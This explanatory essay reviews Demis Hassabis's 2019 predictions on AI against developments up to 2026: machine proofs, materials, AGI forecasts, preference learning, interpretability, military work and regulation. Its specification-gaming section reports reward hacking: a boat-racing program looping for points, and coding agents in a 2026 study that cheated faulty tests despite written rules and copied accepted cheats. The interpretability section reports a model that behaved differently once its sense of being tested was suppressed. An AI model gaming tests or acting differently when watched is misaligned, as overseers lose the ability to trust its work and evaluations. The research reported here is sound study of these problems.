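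An unreleased OpenAI model generated most of this work, according to 凤凰网科技's *矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's mathematics archive. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open research questions and kept 730 manuscripts. Each selected result used an average of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. People chose the questions, but nobody steered this proof as Alpöge steered his, and most specialists did not expect the answer. The exponent is also machine-checked. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes an outside rebuild of the Lean code that passed two separate checkers.

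DeepMind had attacked the same problem in 2022 with the 2019 approach. AlphaTensor, a descendant of AlphaZero, searched for ways to multiply matrices by playing a single-player game. It found a method for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices in binary arithmetic with 47 multiplications instead of 49. This was a real discovery, though a small one compared with improving the exponent itself.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis was the most famous prize in mathematics, so it seems too strict to hold out for a discovery about the physical world, even though mathematics has no Nobel prize. The discovery signpost is therefore "borne out", a little over seven years after Hassabis named it. Mathematics does have the clear reward that Hadsell thought most tasks lacked, since a proof checker's result is as unambiguous as a win at chess. Mowshowitz quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the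 same methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. Marcus agrees that testing is what matters, but thinks much less of the world can be tested.

### Batteries and solar materials

Materials are harder to test. In November 2023 a Google DeepMind team described GNoME, a system that searches for new crystals. It proposes candidates, mostly by swapping elements in known crystals, and a neural network predicts which will be stable. A slower physics calculation checks those, and the results go back into the network's training. The team reported 2.2 million new structures and judged about 380,000 of them stable enough to try making.

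Like AlphaZero, GNoME produces its own training data, but it does not use reinforcement learning. It also calculates only whether a crystal should hold together, not whether it would be useful. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were slight variations on known materials, and others contained scarce radioactive elements. Researchers at Berkeley reported that their robotic laboratory, which had used GNoME's data to help choose targets, made 41 new compounds in 17 days. A group that included Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reanalysed the results and concluded that none of the compounds was new.

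Google DeepMind has since moved towards making materials as well as predicting them. In December 2025 it announced plans for an automated laboratory in Britain, to open in 2026 with superconductors as an early target. No announced battery comes near the figures Hassabis gave Fry. His solar target of doubling efficiency was harder than it sounded. Good silicon panels already turn more than 20% of sunlight into electricity, and a cell with a single light-absorbing layer cannot get much beyond 33%, so doubling would take a different design as well as a better material. Because Hassabis set no deadline, the claim stays "open", as does the idea that an AlphaZero-like system will fulfil it.

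### The dates move closer

Hassabis has given many estimates for AGI since 2019. They have moved closer overall, though not at every step.

| When he spoke | His estimate | Years this implies |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | "in the next decade or two" | 2032 to 2042 |
| January 2025 | probably three to five years | 2028 to 2030 |
| March 2025 | five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| April 2026 | very likely within five years | by 2031 |
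| June 2026 | three to five years, give or take one | about 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | two to three years | 2028 or 2029 |

The 2026 estimates come from 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report on his interview with *The Wall Street Journal*. In four and a half years, the middle of his range moved about eight years closer. Revisions mostly in one direction usually mean the earlier estimates were too cautious. A looser definition of AGI could also have moved the range closer, but he still means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind.

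Shane Legg, Hassabis's co-founder, has changed his AGI forecast much less than Hassabis has. In 2022 he gave even odds for "somewhere around 2030", and in October 2023 he told Dwarkesh Patel the odds were even by 2028. Hassabis's forecast is now roughly the same as Legg's.

Hassabis says AI still lacks original thought. In February 2026 he proposed an "Einstein test", in which researchers would give a system only the scientific knowledge available up to 1901 and see whether it could produce Einstein's 1905 papers, including special relativity, without hints (程, 2026, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*). He had told Fry something similar in 2022, when he said he was looking for a new scientific theory that holds up, or a system that finds its own problem to solve.

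The November proofs, which came a month after the *Journal* interview, would not meet that standard. Einstein's achievement in 1905 was partly to see which question to ask, while the proofs addressed questions people had already posed. Riemann posed his in 1859, and the matrix problem is more than fifty years old. So Hassabis's 2019 signpost was easier to reach than the test he now prefers, and a machine reached it when he still thought AGI was two or three years away.

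### The route in 2026

Hassabis no longer runs the laboratory day to day. Nolan (2026) reported on 5 August, in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, that Hassabis was giving up the post of chief executive in a reorganisation that followed delays to models and several prominent departures. He became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent, Alphabet, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of the laboratory.

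Kavukcuoglu was one of Fry's first guests in 2019, when he was director of research, and he returned to the podcast on 19 November 2026. Google DeepMind's (2026) episode notes contrast the "specialized breakthroughs" of the earlier period, such as AlphaGo and AlphaFold, with Gemini, the company's family of general-purpose models. They list three subjects: why real-world products are essential to building AGI, how Gemini's architecture keeps changing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.

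Products now fill much of the role that Hassabis gave to games, supplying a stream of varied tasks on which researchers can test methods. Google's summary of an earlier interview with Kavukcuoglu about Gemini 3 emphasizes following instructions and using software tools, which customers notice. Unlike a game, a product has no final score, so the company still has to decide what counts as doing well.

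## 2019 to 2026: what became of the statements on safety, openness and military use

In 2019, DeepMind's safety researchers were already working on how to train a system towards a goal for which nobody could write a scoring rule. Two of them, Victoria Krakovna and Jan Leike, appeared in the podcast's episode on robots, *AI, Robot* (2019), whose notes referred listeners to articles by both DeepMind and OpenAI on learning from human preferences. According to DeepMind's transcript, Hassabis listed "how do we specify our goals" among the open technical questions about AGI and expected a lot more work on them "over the next decade or two".

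### Learning from human preferences

OpenAI and DeepMind had published the method together in 2017, and Leike was a co-author. In one demonstration, a simulated one-legged robot began by moving at random. A person watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one in each pair that looked more like a backflip. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict those choices, and reinforcement learning then trained the robot to score well with the reward model. The robot could do backflips after about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The method relies on tasks being easier to judge than to do. In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike gave the example that he could recognise a backflip on video but could not do one.

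With text, the person reads two replies to the same request and picks the better one. The reward model gives each reply a score r, and training adjusts the scores until this formula predicts people's choices as well as possible:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If reply A scores 1.2 and reply B scores 0.2, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 73%. If the person picks B, training narrows the gap. The language model then answers thousands of new requests, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. Laboratories usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the replies drift from what the original model would have written. Without this penalty, the model tends to produce strange text that the reward model rates highly.

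OpenAI published its first results with GPT-2 within two days of the Hassabis interview. Leike moved to OpenAI in 2021 and helped lead the project that applied the method to GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's replies. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's replies to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The same kind of training later produced ChatGPT. A method from the safety researchers therefore contributed more directly to reaching the conversation signpost than anything described in the podcast's two episodes on games.

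### Specification gaming

Since 2018, Krakovna has kept a public list of examples of specification gaming, also called reward hacking, which means meeting a goal as literally stated while missing its purpose. In a classic example from 2016, OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing and catching fire, without finishing the race. It scored on average 20% higher than human players.

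Programs can also exploit a learned reward. Leike told the Future of Life Institute about a program playing the Atari game *Hero*, in which shooting spiders earns points. The program would stand next to a spider, start to fire and turn away. The reward model wrongly counted this as a hit, so the program could repeat it forever. Leike's remedy was to have a person give feedback throughout training and correct the reward model whenever the program found such a loophole.

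Ten years after the boat race, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found the same behaviour in AI agents that write software. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not do the task as specified.

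Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams, where each could open a record of the code its teammates had submitted. These results are from several experiments, all with the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked "accepted" | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |
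| No cheating neighbour, in a network of 256 agents | 2% |
| At least one cheating neighbour, in such a network | 44% |

The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but other agents still copied cheats that had been caught. When Vaid added a sentence to the instructions telling single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated with no example to copy, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. Warnings from honest agents helped, but much less once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted.

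The study was limited to programming problems with faulty tests, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Because all honest solutions failed, a teammate's cheat also gave the agent its first working method, which may explain some of the copying. Not every model copied, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Still, Vaid's agents had been given the rule in writing, whereas the boat-racing program had only a score to guide it. Better language skills have made it easier to tell a system what people want, but they don't ensure that it complies.

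### Understanding and proof

Hassabis hoped for a much better understanding of neural networks "in the next few years", and DeepMind had a project with that aim, which it called virtual brain analytics. Neuroscientists use brain scanners to see which areas are active during a task, and DeepMind wanted to do the same with artificial networks. Researchers now call this kind of work interpretability.

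Neural networks are hard to interpret partly because a single unit usually responds to many unrelated things. Researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe the activity at each moment as a mixture of a few "features" from a very long list. In May 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in words or pictures, and when the researchers amplified it, the model began to claim that it was the bridge. Nobody could do this with a language model in 2019. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a 2025 essay that recent breakthroughs had put the field on track for something like a precise MRI scan of a model. He added that outsiders were right to be alarmed at how little AI companies understood their own systems.

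DeepMind's interpretability team soon lowered its aims. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) announced that the team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems where it could measure progress. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. His first example was Anthropic's work on a Claude model that could often tell when it was being tested. The researchers found activity inside the network that accompanied this suspicion, and when they suppressed it, the model misbehaved somewhat more. The finding was useful and did not require a full account of how the model works. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reported that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

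Nanda was Fry's guest on 10 July 2026, in an episode that Google DeepMind's notes describe as covering both the "surprising, elegant structures" inside a network and the "inherent limits" of looking for them. Anthropic's team has also changed course. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team would concentrate on work likely to help safety within about 18 months. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they do write catches less. Anthropic has had some success training Claude to translate its internal activity into ordinary text, a technique the company calls a natural language autoencoder. Monitors based on such tools already run in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

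The proofs have not arrived. Engineers have proved safety properties of small networks, such as experimental aircraft collision-avoidance systems with a few hundred units each, but nobody has published a proof that a frontier model will never help with a cyberattack, for example. One obstacle is the size of frontier models. Another is stating what to prove, because harmful advice, unlike a sorted list, has no exact definition.

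In a cryptographic system from November 2026, described in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), a provider commits to a particular model and then attaches to each reply a proof that this model produced it. Even a flawless proof would show only which model produced a reply, not whether the reply is dangerous. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the prototype ran on a 400-billion-parameter model and needed about 72 times as much computing as normal use, or 94 times under the heaviest load. The team has proved properties of the protocol in Lean but cannot guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

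In 2022 Hassabis told Fry that, close to AGI, it might be best to pause and "maybe even prove things mathematically" about the systems' limits. According to the *DeepMind* excerpts on LessWrong, he had told the mathematician Terence Tao that such proofs were more pressing than the Riemann hypothesis. A computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November 2026, but nobody has yet proved the limits of a frontier model. The claim about understanding AI systems has partly held up. Researchers knew much more by September 2024 than in 2019, but still could not explain most of what a large model does.

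### Military and surveillance work

Google first published its AI Principles in June 2018. Bicheno (2025), in *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles… well, it has others*, links them to a staff revolt over Project Maven, a US defence programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. According to Data Center Dynamics, Google promised not to pursue weapons, or technologies for surveillance that broke international norms. It said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. Hassabis made no such exception when he ruled out "military and surveillance" applications in 2019.

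Google removed both promises on 4 February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika defended the new principles in a post, Google's *Responsible AI*, without mentioning the removal. Fortune (2025) reported that when the news agency AFP asked about the promises, a spokesperson referred it to a company blog post that did not mention them either.

The post gave two main reasons. First, AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and governments and standards bodies now had their own frameworks for it. Second, there was a global competition for AI leadership, and the post argued that democracies should lead and companies should help to support "national security". In place of the bans, Google promised to follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to ask whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks". It would also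 consider whether the work needed special development or could rely on widely available technology.

That last test makes it easier to sell a general-purpose model to an army than to build a weapon for one. In 2019 Hassabis worried about this kind of indirect use, telling Fry that anyone who publishes a powerful algorithm has to think about what others might do with it.

In May 2024, before the change, nearly 200 DeepMind staff signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts, *Time* magazine reported. The contracts have grown since. The Pentagon gave Google a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and in December it opened an internal AI service with Gemini as the first model. In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. The Information reported that month that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon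 use its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. The agreement included language against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight, but gave Google no veto over lawful operations.

The case for the change is serious. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, drones became central to that war, and China's AI companies are now close behind America's. A democracy could be worse protected if its best laboratories refuse all defence work than if they set conditions on it. But Senator Edward Markey argued, in a letter his office published, that the promise to pursue AI responsibly was too vague to replace a specific ban. Human Rights Watch argued that the reversal showed why voluntary principles are no substitute for law.

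The critics have the better argument about the promise itself, even if the defence work is justified. Rivalry with China was well known in 2019, and a company gives up little by refusing military work when few armies are asking for its products. Hassabis had also said that these uses "would be bad for society", a reason that did not depend on competition. The post did not explain why he had changed his mind about that. A year later, the company's report on responsible AI, Google (2026), still referred to the 2025 version of the principles. This commitment counts as "abandoned".

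### Publishing

DeepMind's publication practices have changed more gradually. The company described Chinchilla's training in detail in 2022, but its reports on Gemini have disclosed little about the models' design or training data. In May 2024 it published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* without the code. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest, and six months later DeepMind released the code for academic use.

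In April 2025 seven current and former researchers told the *Financial Times* that DeepMind had tightened its policy on publishing research. They said that generative AI papers it considered strategic could be delayed six months, and that authors had to convince several reviewers before publishing. One said the company had blocked a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT for fear of looking hostile. DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year and that its changes preserved researchers' ability to publish.

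In 2019 Hassabis questioned the free exchange of research with dangerous applications. That reservation would justify withholding a method for designing viruses, but not delaying publication to protect Gemini's market position. He was also confident that a company could publish its research and stay ahead by innovating faster. The transformer is a strong counterexample. Five years after Google researchers published it, OpenAI used it to build the product that put Google on the defensive. DeepMind still publishes a great deal of science, but no longer the main methods behind its most important models, so the verdict on openness is "partly".

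### Rules of the road

Hassabis's model for agreeing on rules was biology. A famous precedent there began in July 1974, when a group of American scientists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February, scientists at a conference at Asilomar, in California, agreed on safety rules, and the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976. The process was easier because the institutes paid for much of the research and could withhold the money.

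AI has no such funder. The European Union's AI Act has applied to makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The United States and China both signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023, but it was not binding, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025. Americans have not agreed on domestic rules either. A draft federal bill from Anthropic leaked in 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) judged it not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

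Hassabis's proposals have become more specific. In interviews in 2025 he suggested an international AGI research centre modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a body like the United Nations to oversee how countries used the systems. At Davos in January 2026 an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in, and he said he thought so.

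Companies that agree to slow AI development may face challenges under competition law. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

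A slowdown would also need a way to detect cheating. Anthropic suggests that its cryptographic proofs could help check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development, but proving which model answered a customer doesn't show what a laboratory is training in private. The forecast remains "open". Agreement by September 2029 looks unlikely, though Asilomar shows that rules can come quickly once scientists and their funders want the same thing.

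### Whether a technical lead buys influence

Hassabis thought DeepMind's technical lead would make people listen to it on ethics, and that other companies would follow its example. OpenAI took the lead in language models soon afterwards, so DeepMind's history is weak evidence about whether a technical leader can have that influence.

In February 2026 Anthropic, then among the technical leaders, refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI quickly signed its own agreement with the Pentagon, and Google signed one in April. Anthropic's two concerns were heard and reappeared in the wording of its rivals' agreements, but those rivals took the work.

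Google's ownership of DeepMind also matters. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had rejected DeepMind's bids for more independence. After the 2022 podcast, a commenter on the *DeepMind* excerpts predicted that Google would ignore the laboratory's safety committee once real money was at stake. The February 2025 change doesn't quite fit that prediction, since Hassabis put his name to it.

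The argument about influence has partly held up, because people listen to a leader but don't necessarily follow it. The argument also undermines the commitments it was meant to support. If a laboratory needs the lead to have any say on ethics, any promise that might lose it the lead also threatens its influence, which gives the laboratory an ethical-sounding reason to drop the promise.
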